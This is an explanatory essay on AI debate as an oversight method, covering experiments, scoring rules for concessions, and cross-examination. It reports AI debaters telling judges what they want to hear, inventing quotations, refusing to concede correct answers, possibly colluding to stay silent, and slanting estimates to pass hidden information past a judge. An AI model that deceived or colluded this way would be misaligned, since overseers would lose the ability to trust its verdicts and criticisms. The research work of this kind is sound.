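Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the other models. Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive than rewarding the model for agreeing with what the judge already thought. A single argument with no questions from the judge, which is closer to Roger's design, did no better than that baseline. The experiment was small and relied on models lying well when told to. Measuring the incentive requires someone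 to argue each side of every question, so assigning sides is useful even in a system that will later let models choose.

### Whether models choose what they believe

In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger said he most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and tests whether it learns to argue for things it thinks are wrong because they are easier to argue for. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group behind the large experiment of October 2026, is relevant to this question, although it involved no training. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the question was reworded.

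They then asked each model which side it would rather defend, and described a judge likely to disagree with it. In one case, the model had put doing one's duty above retribution, and they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face one.

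If a model knows what the judge wants to hear, its choice of side is poor evidence of what it believes. Training would presumably teach it this, since the judge's preferences determine the reward.

Carro and colleagues also had the models argue both for and against their own views, this time with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and without an invented personality for it. All four models were more persuasive on the side they believed, which the team took as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge usually picked the same side of a question whoever argued it, about 85% of the time in debates. If the models share many of the judge's opinions, they would often be defending the side the judge already favoured when they argued for their own beliefs, and would win more without arguing better. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those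 against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant, so a model assigned a side it rejects may write what looks like the better argument and still lose.

### A critic that may agree

Kenton and colleagues suggested a further version of open debate in which both debaters choose freely and may end up on the same side. The experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026 comes close to this. In their method, proposer-critic debate, one copy of a model (the proposer) writes a solution, and another copy (the critic) decides whether to agree that it is correct. The two then make two rounds of speeches, and neither may change position before the weaker judge gives a verdict.

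The two debaters speak simultaneously in each round, so neither sees the other's latest speech or gets the last word. This is a sensible precaution because when Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Kenton and colleagues, however, had found no such effect.

The prompts described the exchange as a collaborative review. The proposer and critic would both win if the solution was right and the critic agreed, and both would lose if it was wrong and the critic missed the fault. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the models on these outcomes, so the rules affected behaviour only through the prompts. They compared the method with open consultancy, so no model under either method had to defend an answer it rejected.

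The problems came from programming contests (976 of them) and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and fill in a grid exactly. The main measure was macro-F1, which treats spotting right solutions and spotting wrong ones as equally important. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

where *h* counts the solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, *f* those it wrongly puts there, and *m* those it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Take 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and a judge who approves them all. The judge is 70% accurate, but scores 0.82 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The measure suits this experiment because consultancy tends to make judges approve more of everything.

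The last two columns of the table give the consultancy figure first, then the debate figure. Wrong approvals are a percentage of all solutions. The last column gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong approvals | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 99 → 98 |
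| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 88 → 91 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 67 → 53 |

The first three gains are too large to attribute to chance. The other two pairings show no detectable effect, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three points in one and five in the other. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one produced no comparable improvement, so the benefit came from the critic and not just from extra text.

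The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently. A simpler prompt without those warnings raised the consultancy score by about eight points and left the debate score almost unchanged, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. The warnings apparently led the judge to reject correct programs. In one debate, both participants correctly described how a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented.

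### When the critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better at checking solutions than the judge is on its own. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two pairings, where the critic was about as good at checking as the judge.

A later rerun that used the larger Qwen model as judge as well as debater fits this condition. Debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Compared with the earlier run, the judge did much better without a critic but about the same with one, so the critic had less to add.

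The judge also has to check what the critic says. In one contest problem, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. The proposer's code ruled out totals smaller than the number of nodes. When the judge saw only the solution, it reran the problem's examples and approved the code. The critic argued that the minimum total is higher, because even the flattest tree with three nodes gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge redid this calculation, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and found that the code accepted this impossible request.

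In another problem, the critic for gpt-oss-120B pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the code did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. This judge checked 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, and 31% when a critic took part. It seems to have weighed the critic's claims alongside the proposer's when it could have traced the program itself.

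A judge can check an objection without being able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles unaided, but after a debate its verdict was wrong on 8.3% of the proposed solutions. The checking rates are less certain than the verdicts because Claude Opus produced them by reading transcripts, and no human checked its labels. The five pairings also can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two.

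In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest testing both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate. Their pilot debates on mathematics suggest that the kind of question also matters. Models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong.

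### What a free choice loses

The critics agreed with wrong solutions far more often than they objected to right ones, except in the smaller Qwen pairing, where the two numbers were closer. Based on the counts that Elasky and colleagues report, Gemini's critic agreed with about 22% of the wrong solutions it saw, and the critics from Opus and gpt-oss agreed with about half. Their objections were much more reliable. When Gemini's critic objected, the solution was wrong 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Opus and 67% for the smaller Qwen debater.

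A critic assigned to object would object to every solution, so the judge would learn nothing from an objection without examining the reasons for it. Letting the critic choose makes the objection itself informative, but it also leaves no one to oppose a wrong answer when both debaters make the same mistake, which happens often because they are copies of one model. In 85% to 100% of the wrongful agreements that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's approach to the problem and looked for errors only within it. Suppose Alice misreads "sort this list" as also asking her to drop repeated values, and Bob misreads it the same way. He will test her solution on several lists, find every result in order, and agree with her.

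An opponent with an assigned side would have had to keep looking, and might have reread the instructions. But that opponent would have to find fault with every correct program too, and false objections to programs can be convincing. Even with a free choice, critics wrongly objected to 3% to 11% of all the solutions to programming problems, compared with less than 2% on the puzzles. A bad trace through a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it, whereas a judge can quickly catch a false rule in a puzzle by checking it against the worked examples. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critics should be free to agree, and that developers should reward them for objections a judge can test. One could also bring in a second critic, told to disagree, whenever the first one agrees. That would cost more, and the judge would have to know that the second critic had no choice.

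The later speeches had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Neither team trained its debaters, and a model trained on the debate's outcome might learn to use the extra rounds better.

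The ban on changing position may be part of the reason. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct rule and predicted the same row as the proposer, but misread the proposer's grid and reported a 7 where there was a 6. The proposer quoted the row back, and the critic repeated its objection. Another critic left out a step when tracing a correct program, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Neither critic could have changed its stance even if it had seen the mistake. A second round might be more useful if critics could withdraw an objection and the scoring gave them a reason to.

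## How a concession is scored

A little arithmetic shows how strongly a zero-sum verdict discourages concessions. Suppose the judge gives a single verdict at the end, worth +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. If Bob concedes, he gets −1. If he argues on and still has a probability *q* of winning, he can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

which is more than −1 whenever *q* is above zero. At exactly zero the two choices are equal, so conceding is never better than arguing on. The debaters in the original proposal resign only at that point, where it costs them nothing.

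In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, as one would expect from this scoring, even though his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. Another version of the prompt told him never to suggest that a solution was correct, and after training he nitpicked in the same way under both. For example, he quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Training a debater on the verdict would make the ban on conceding that Carro and colleagues imposed largely unnecessary.

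Bob can often tell when Alice is right, so his refusal to concede withholds useful information from the judge. Kenton and colleagues showed this by rewarding Bob for classifying solutions as right or wrong according to an answer key, which he learned to do reasonably well. They also tried rewarding him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so that confirming a right solution earned him as much reward as exposing a wrong one. He improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or slow to revise its verdicts. Both rewards require an answer key, but debate is meant for questions that don't have one, so a rule that encourages honest concessions would have to rely on the judge's impressions alone.

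### Scoring every turn

The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed such a rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would show a human what is wrong with it. Alice opens with an answer, the debaters take turns, and the debate may end at random after any turn. The judge scores each statement as it comes, on the assumption that nobody will rebut it:

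- An apparently decisive rebuttal earns the speaker +1 and costs the other debater 2.
- Conceding earns 0, and so does saying something unconvincing.

Suppose the sorting program is correct, but Bob says that it loses repeated values and the judge believes him. Bob gets +1 and Alice −2. Alice then points to the line that collects equal items, and this time Alice gets +1 and Bob −2. Bob concedes, and both finish with −1. If he had conceded at the start, both would have finished with 0.

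The points add up over the debate, so a debater who has already lied faces the same choice as one who hasn't. Another lie risks another 2 points, while conceding loses no more points. With a single verdict at the end, by contrast, a debater who has fallen behind may as well risk a lie.

Whether Bob should reply or concede depends on the probability *s* that his reply convinces the judge and the probability *r* that Alice later rebuts it. Ignoring anything that happens after her rebuttal, his expected score for replying is *s* − 2*r*, so replying beats conceding only when *s* is more than twice *r*. A false objection that convinces the judge 60% of the time and is successfully rebutted 50% of the time has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. A true one that convinces the judge 80% of the time and is successfully rebutted 10% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

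The same calculation can discourage a true objection. If Bob has found a real bug but Alice has a 45% chance of explaining it away, an objection that convinces the judge 80% of the time is worth −0.1, so Bob does better by staying quiet. Demski estimated that the rule would favour honesty in every case only if the easiest lie were twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true rebuttal.

Demski set the penalty at 2 because of the chance of getting the last word. Take a lie that the judge is certain to believe and that Alice is certain to rebut if she gets another turn. If the debate ends after Bob's turn with probability *p*, and being rebutted costs *c*, the lie earns

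1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

on average. That is *p* when the penalty is 1, and 2*p* − 1 when it is 2.

| Chance that the debate ends (*p*) | Lie earns, penalty 1 | Lie earns, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | 0 |

Conceding earns 0, so with a penalty of 1 the lie always has a higher expected score. That penalty would also make every exchange zero-sum, which is why Demski gave up zero-sum scoring. Any penalty above 1/(1 − *p*) deters this lie, not just 2. At *p* = 0.2, the threshold is 1.25. Raising the penalty deters more lies but also more true objections, because *s* then has to exceed *c* times *r*.

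The rule also works only if the debaters can't predict which speech will be last. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's critique always came last. Under Demski's scoring, he would have earned +1 for any critique the judge believed, with no risk of a rebuttal. Letting Alice reply last would only give her the same advantage.

### The case for staying zero-sum

In July 2020, Vojtěch Kovařík argued that debate works only if the debaters' interests are completely opposed. Demski quotes an example of his in which a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

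The way a confused judge scores a debate can determine whether a debater points out a fatal flaw. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and the debate is even, so staying quiet is worth 0. Pointing out the flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge and, if it doesn't, a 55% chance of winning. If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0 to both debaters, speaking up is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09. If a confused judge makes both debaters lose, speaking up is worth 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the debater doesn't mention the flaw. Kovařík concluded that any departure from zero-sum rewards is likely to create a conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' combined reward.

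Demski replied that the example is an argument against punishing both debaters for an unclear debate, which his rule doesn't do. But he accepted that the general worry applies to his rule. Each successful rebuttal gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so the pair loses a point overall. Their combined score is therefore highest if neither rebuts the other, even when an answer is wrong. Demski likened the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other although both would be better off if neither did. The difference he noted is that a debater can resign to stop the losses.

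He didn't expect this to lead to a pact of silence, provided that training rewards each statement only for its immediate results, because a debater trained that way would take the +1 whenever it could. This is reasonable for a model that learns only from immediate results, but Demski allowed that a model might develop longer-term aims. Rules that rewarded both debaters for agreeing would make silence even more tempting and so encourage collusion.

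Kenton and colleagues provide the only experimental evidence on this point, and it is limited. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training Alice without a critic, and possibly worse. The runs don't show whether the draws caused this.

### More than one equilibrium

Honesty is an equilibrium of Demski's game. If Alice exposes every lie and concedes to every truth, Bob can't gain by lying. But there can be other equilibria if the judge finds some false rebuttals of true statements convincing. A debater who expects an attack on anything it says will resign at once to avoid losing 2 points repeatedly, and its opponent can then open with any statement.

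The transcript can therefore be the same whether Bob concedes to Alice's answer honestly or out of fear. His concession is good evidence for her answer if it is honest and worthless otherwise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later theoretical paper, counts a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Demski's rule doesn't meet that standard, and he said he had no training method sure to find the honest equilibrium.

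Once Alice has learned to answer correctly, even an honest Bob would concede immediately. The model would then get little practice at exposing false objections, although the threat of exposure keeps Bob honest. Demski thought this would slow training only slightly, because Bob can still earn points whenever Alice makes a mistake. Requiring Bob to give his own answer before conceding would lengthen debates, but it would force him to lie whenever Alice had already given the best answer.

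The rule has one advantage that doesn't depend on the scoring arithmetic. Because both debaters are supposed to be honest, researchers could penalise lying directly if they could detect it inside a model. In a zero-sum debate where the second player is supposed to defend a plausible falsehood, the same penalty might stop training from making progress.

### What Demski withdrew and what Shah conceded

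Rohin Shah, later part of the team behind the 2026 training experiment, asked in the comments why the scoring had to change. He argued that honesty is already an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. If Alice is honest, can answer every false rebuttal, and has enough time for every chain of argument to finish, she eventually says something Bob can't convincingly rebut, and she wins. No strategy can do better than always winning, so she has no reason to give up honesty. Bob may keep arguing until the debate ends, but the user can ignore him and take Alice's answer.

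Demski objected that Bob also has no reason to be honest. If he can always find another convincing rebuttal, the winner is whoever speaks last, and an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. Shah accepted that honesty might be only a weak equilibrium in that case, meaning a debater would lose nothing by abandoning it. But he pointed out that Demski's own rule does worse. Suppose Alice opens with a lie, Bob knows the true rebuttal, and Alice has a convincing false reply ready. Bob would gain 1 point by speaking and then lose 2, so he concedes and the judge never hears the rebuttal. Demski agreed that this was "really bad."

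Shah then argued more generally that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski agreed, and instead hoped that lies are harder to find than truths during training, so that a model that is already honest might never learn to lie well. The larger penalty was meant to stop dishonest debaters from arguing forever, but if lies are hard to find, they would have trouble doing that under zero-sum scoring too. Demski added a note to the post saying that he hadn't provided "much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring."

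Shah backed away from a separate claim, that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies a weak form of factored cognition. This is the idea that every question with a correct answer can be broken down into a tree of smaller questions that a human can check. Demski gave the example of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The true answer might be fish, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't find that answer, and accepted that their disagreement about scoring had little to do with factored cognition.

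The 2026 experiment gives Shah's main point some support, because Alice's accuracy held up even though Bob stopped conceding. In one test with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice still learned to solve the problems about as well as in ordinary debate. An overseer who only wants a better Alice may be able to tolerate a Bob who never concedes, but his behavior is still a problem for an overseer who relies on the verdict or on his criticism of a particular answer.

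### Judging by what a debater can't produce

A judge who chooses the rule for picking a winner more carefully might not need concessions. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces in advance each debater's chance of winning for every possible pair of moves. The debaters then make one move each, at the same time, and care only about winning. They can't lie, because the facts determine which arguments are available to them, but they can always do nothing.

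A concession in this game would be a move like any other. A debater would never choose it over a move with some chance of winning if it guaranteed defeat, so the judge has to detect a weak case in some other way. Heckett and Conitzer's example is a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know the full record. One has 32 historical examples supporting their side and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only 4 from each.

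Both economists can supply four examples, so four examples alone don't show which side has more support. The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference beforehand, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can form only 70, so the first is much more likely to have a set that fits. If each economist knows which examples the other has, the politician can use a suitable random rule to identify the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

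When debaters don't know each other's options, the judge can rank all possible moves at random and pick the debater with the higher-ranked move as the winner. A debater with 100 moves would then beat one with 10,000 only about 1% of the time. Finding the best possible rule is much harder. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

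These rules help only when the side that should win has more arguments available, which isn't the case in the sorting dispute. A program that loses repeated values still sorts many other lists correctly, so Alice could produce far more supporting examples than Bob, who needs only one counterexample. The judge must also be able to verify the arguments, and a judge who can't follow the code may be unable to do so.

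### Making delay or a change of mind costly

Deducting points for each extra turn gives debaters a reason to concede even when the verdict is all or nothing. If the deduction is *k*, arguing for one more turn has an expected score of 2*q* − 1 − *k*, while conceding scores −1. Bob should therefore concede when *q*, his chance of winning, falls below *k*/2, which is 5% if the deduction is 0.1. His concession then means that he doesn't expect to persuade the judge, which may be because he is wrong or because his objection is correct but hard to explain.

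The economics paper *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models a similar choice faced by two jurors, each with some private evidence about a defendant's guilt. One juror worries more about acquitting the guilty, and the other about convicting the innocent. They take turns proposing a verdict, incur a penalty for every round, and stop when one accepts the other's proposal. A juror with stronger evidence holds out longer, so the other juror can treat persistence as evidence.

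A juror in this model may concede because the other juror's persistence has convinced them, or while still thinking the verdict wrong. Jurors who have little bias, or who lose a lot from delay, concede because they are convinced. If jurors lose little enough from delay, the debate soon becomes a test of endurance. Jurors may also keep arguing for a verdict they no longer believe in, because they can still concede later and may learn from the other's next reply. The model therefore doesn't support treating every delayed concession as dishonest.

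When the jurors are only slightly biased, making one more eager to convict leads the other to resist harder, and both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals become less common. When the jurors are very biased or very patient, the other juror gives in instead, and wrongful convictions rise.

But Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues assume that both jurors would convict anyone they knew to be guilty and acquit anyone they knew to be innocent. This excludes partisans, who want the same verdict whatever the facts. A debater who is assigned a side and rewarded for winning is a partisan. A penalty for delay can make such a debater give up sooner, but it can't make the debater concede because the other side is right.

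Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, attached the cost to changing one's mind instead. Two debaters hold views on several propositions, and each valid argument rules out some combination of views. Anyone holding that combination has to move to the nearest one still standing. A debater's payoff is

*u* = *wv* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs held at the end, *d* the number of changes of mind along the way, and *w* the value placed on a true belief. With *w* at 2.5, replacing a false belief with a true one in a single change is worth 1.5, but a debater who needs three changes to gain one true belief loses 0.5.

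When *w*, which measures how much the debaters care about truth, is low, both refuse to argue and their beliefs are no better than chance. At moderate values, in longer debates, one debater keeps testing and revising its own beliefs while the other free-rides by choosing arguments less likely to disturb its own. In a narrow range of values, however, the debaters vary their strategies at random, and raising *w* makes each more likely to use arguments that hinder the other, so both end up with fewer true beliefs.

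These results assume that debaters accept only valid arguments. When Handfield and colleagues allowed debaters to accept some invalid ones, refusing to debate became the equilibrium over much of the range they studied. A debater that can't trust arguments to lead towards the truth has little to gain from changing its mind, so debating is worth the risk only if it cares a great deal about being right.

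## Partial concessions and cross-examination

A debater can concede a single claim without conceding her answer, which would end the debate. Alice could truthfully admit that the sorting program is slow on lists already in order and still defend her answer, because speed doesn't affect whether the program loses repeated values. A partial concession like this saves the judge from checking a point that doesn't matter.

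Barnes, Christiano and colleagues made such concessions part of the rules in debate experiments they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, which they describe in *Writeup*. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the opponent's argument. The opponent must either concede each objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it, which can make it the subject of the next round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

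Challenging is therefore risky even for a debater who is right. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of winning until Bob raises a false but confusing objection to one of her minor claims. If she would have an 80% chance of winning a round about that objection but an 85% chance of winning after conceding it, she should concede. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any objection a debater conceded. For reasons like this one, the researchers were "pretty sure" that the instruction was wrong.

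Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. A judge who doesn't understand the subject can only guess, but the debaters often know where the mistake is. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes suggested letting a debater choose in return for a small deduction from its score. A debater that has found a real flaw recovers the lost points by winning, while one that hasn't keeps losing points.

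### Arguments nobody answers

A debater can also concede a point by ignoring it. In competitive policy debate, judges usually treat an argument as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it, so a team can lose a round over one argument it dropped. In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Bob can therefore ignore nine of Alice's ten claims and win by showing that the tenth is a lie. His silence about the other nine may mean that he accepts them, or only that the tenth was the easiest to refute.

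The judge can learn from an opponent's silence only if the opponent had a chance and a reason to reply. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that judges got wrong. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's. In 21%, the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side. Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule about lies, because their debaters sometimes misread the story and so said false things. Judges still usually decided against anyone caught in an obvious lie.

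AI debaters may be weak at answering each other's arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did about as well after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments as they did after a debate. Either the debaters weren't effectively refuting each other, or the judges weren't using the refutations. If debaters rarely refute each other, an unanswered claim is hardly more credible than one nobody had the chance to attack.

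### What a reply gives away

A debater's choice of counterargument can imply a concession. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein describe asking students in Tel Aviv about two friends who disagree about a band. One friend praises the musician on the far left. The other can reply that the second musician from the left was terrible, or that the fourth was. About 66% of the students found the reply about the second musician more persuasive. Someone who skips to the fourth musician seems to admit that the second and third were good.

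Glazer and Rubinstein built a model in which a listener is right to reason this way. Each of five facts favours one of two debaters, with equal probability, and the debater with at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five, but each may reveal only one, and neither can lie. If the listener accepts any reply as good enough, the second debater wins almost every time, and the verdict is wrong in 15 of the 32 possible cases. The best rules are wrong in only 3. One of them accepts only certain replies:

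| First debater cites | Second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater cites fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3. Fact 3 favours the second debater, but the listener can infer that fact 2 doesn't, since citing fact 2 would have won. The first debater now has two facts and needs at least one of the remaining two, which it gets in three cases out of four. The listener therefore sides with the first debater.

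In the sorting dispute, Alice might say that the program handles repeated values, and Bob might reply that it crashes on an empty list. The judge could infer that Bob knows of no list with repeated values that breaks it. But one failure makes a program incorrect, so Bob may have conceded Alice's point and still deserve to win. The inference also assumes that Bob knows about every failure and can't invent one, and an AI debater may not meet either condition.

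### Ambiguity and cross-examination

A debater can avoid conceding anything by being vague. Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg containing an air bubble melts. Debaters with the wrong answer pretended not to understand questions, or replied with new questions. In the iceberg debate, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air, depending on which claim the opponent attacked. Even able judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer.

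Alice could use the word "correct" in the same way. Suppose the sorting program really does lose repeated values, and Alice wants to persuade the judge that a company can safely use it to sort a list of payments. She makes two claims:

1. The program is correct.
2. A correct sorting program is safe to use on payments.

If Bob challenges the first claim, Alice says "correct" means the output is always in order, which is true of this program. If he challenges the second, she says a correct program returns every item, so no payment can go missing. Each defence works by itself, but no single meaning of "correct" makes both claims true. A judge who reads only the disputed claim may miss the switch, and Bob has only 250 characters to explain it.

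Cross-examination lets Bob find out what Alice means before he picks a claim to challenge. The system saves a copy of Alice from just after she wrote the two claims. Bob asks this copy whether a correct program must return both 3s from the list 3, 1, 3.

| The copy's answer | Bob's next move |
|---|---|
| Yes | He challenges claim 1 and shows that the program returns 1, 3 |
| No | He challenges claim 2, because a program that is "correct" in this sense can drop a payment |
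| Sometimes yes, sometimes no | He repeats the question and quotes two contradictory answers |
| It won't say | He quotes the refusal if Alice later relies on either meaning |

The copy of Alice remembers nothing after the moment she finished writing, so it doesn't know which claim Bob will challenge and can't pick the convenient answer. Bob then quotes the question and answer to the judge instead of making his own argument, and Alice must accept the answer as what she meant. This is like letting Bob add an entry to her commitment store on demand. Bob can question the copy about ten times and choose which answer to quote, so a copy that answers at random will soon contradict itself.

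Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need, but there would have been far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater without the later knowledge. With a language model, this only requires deleting messages from the model's input.

People can't forget on request, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. One lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer take the debate back to the earlier round, have the opponent settle on an answer, and continue from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

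In the other version, each debater has a partner outside the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner correctly picks the one from Bob's partner. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and a commenter pointed out that a guess would be right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should demand the test.

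### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle much harder questions. Without it, everything that matters has to fit in the transcript. A computer with enough memory for one transcript could find the result of perfect play by going through every possible debate in turn, so ordinary debate can't settle questions outside PSPACE.

Suppose Alice claims a false result for a computation with exponentially many steps, where the machine's state at each step is too large to write down in the transcript. When she miscounted primes, she had to give exact numbers, so Bob could find the faulty half of the range. Here she can only describe the halfway state vaguely, so she can interpret that description one way when defending the first half of the computation and another way when defending the second.

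Bob can stop this by taking a copy of Alice as she was at the start of the debate and asking it about single bits, such as bit 12 of the state after step 5,000. The copy doesn't know where the debate will go, so unless it contradicts itself, its answers give one fixed account of the whole computation. If that account ends in a false result, some step in it doesn't follow from the one before. Bob steers the debate to that step, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If Alice changes one of those bits, Bob quotes the copy's answer against her.

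NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, and here the copy's possible answers replace a written one. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. The result assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copy will say, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making both debaters copies of the same model. It also assumes that debaters can handle exponentially long computations, which no real model can do in general.

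Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols an honest debater could follow with a realistic amount of work. In their simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. After training, users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, so his silence counts as accepting every step.

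A second version allows for human judgments that vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find it seriously flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who find it seriously flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the review, but under the paper's formula, one disputed estimate takes millions of them even when errors don't build up from step to step.

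Since the judge accepts any estimate that is close enough, Bob has no reason to object to small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that Alice can slant many estimates slightly and still win. She can use the slant to convey information about something outside the debate, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob's silence then shows only that no single estimate is far off. The paper suggests having the cross-examiner compare estimates over several rounds, which would expose a persistent slant but give the judge more to check.

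Training could also be unstable. A dishonest Alice needs her copies to agree with each other, but she doesn't want Bob, who is also a copy, to predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move without a private signal. They thought this game had no equilibrium.

### Testing a concession

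Cross-examination could also test whether a concession is sincere. This is an inference from the proposals above, none of which includes such a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest. It describes letting a debater erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point, ask the opponent whether a proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the debate.

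Suppose Bob has argued that the second pile leaves out equal items, and now concedes that it keeps them. An overseer who questioned a copy of Bob before the debate can compare its answer with the concession. If they match, the concession is probably honest. Otherwise, something in the debate changed his answer. To find out what, the judge could give fresh copies of Bob the code and Alice's argument, without the scoring or Bob's concession. If most accept her argument, it probably persuaded Bob too. If most reject it, he may have conceded to avoid a penalty.

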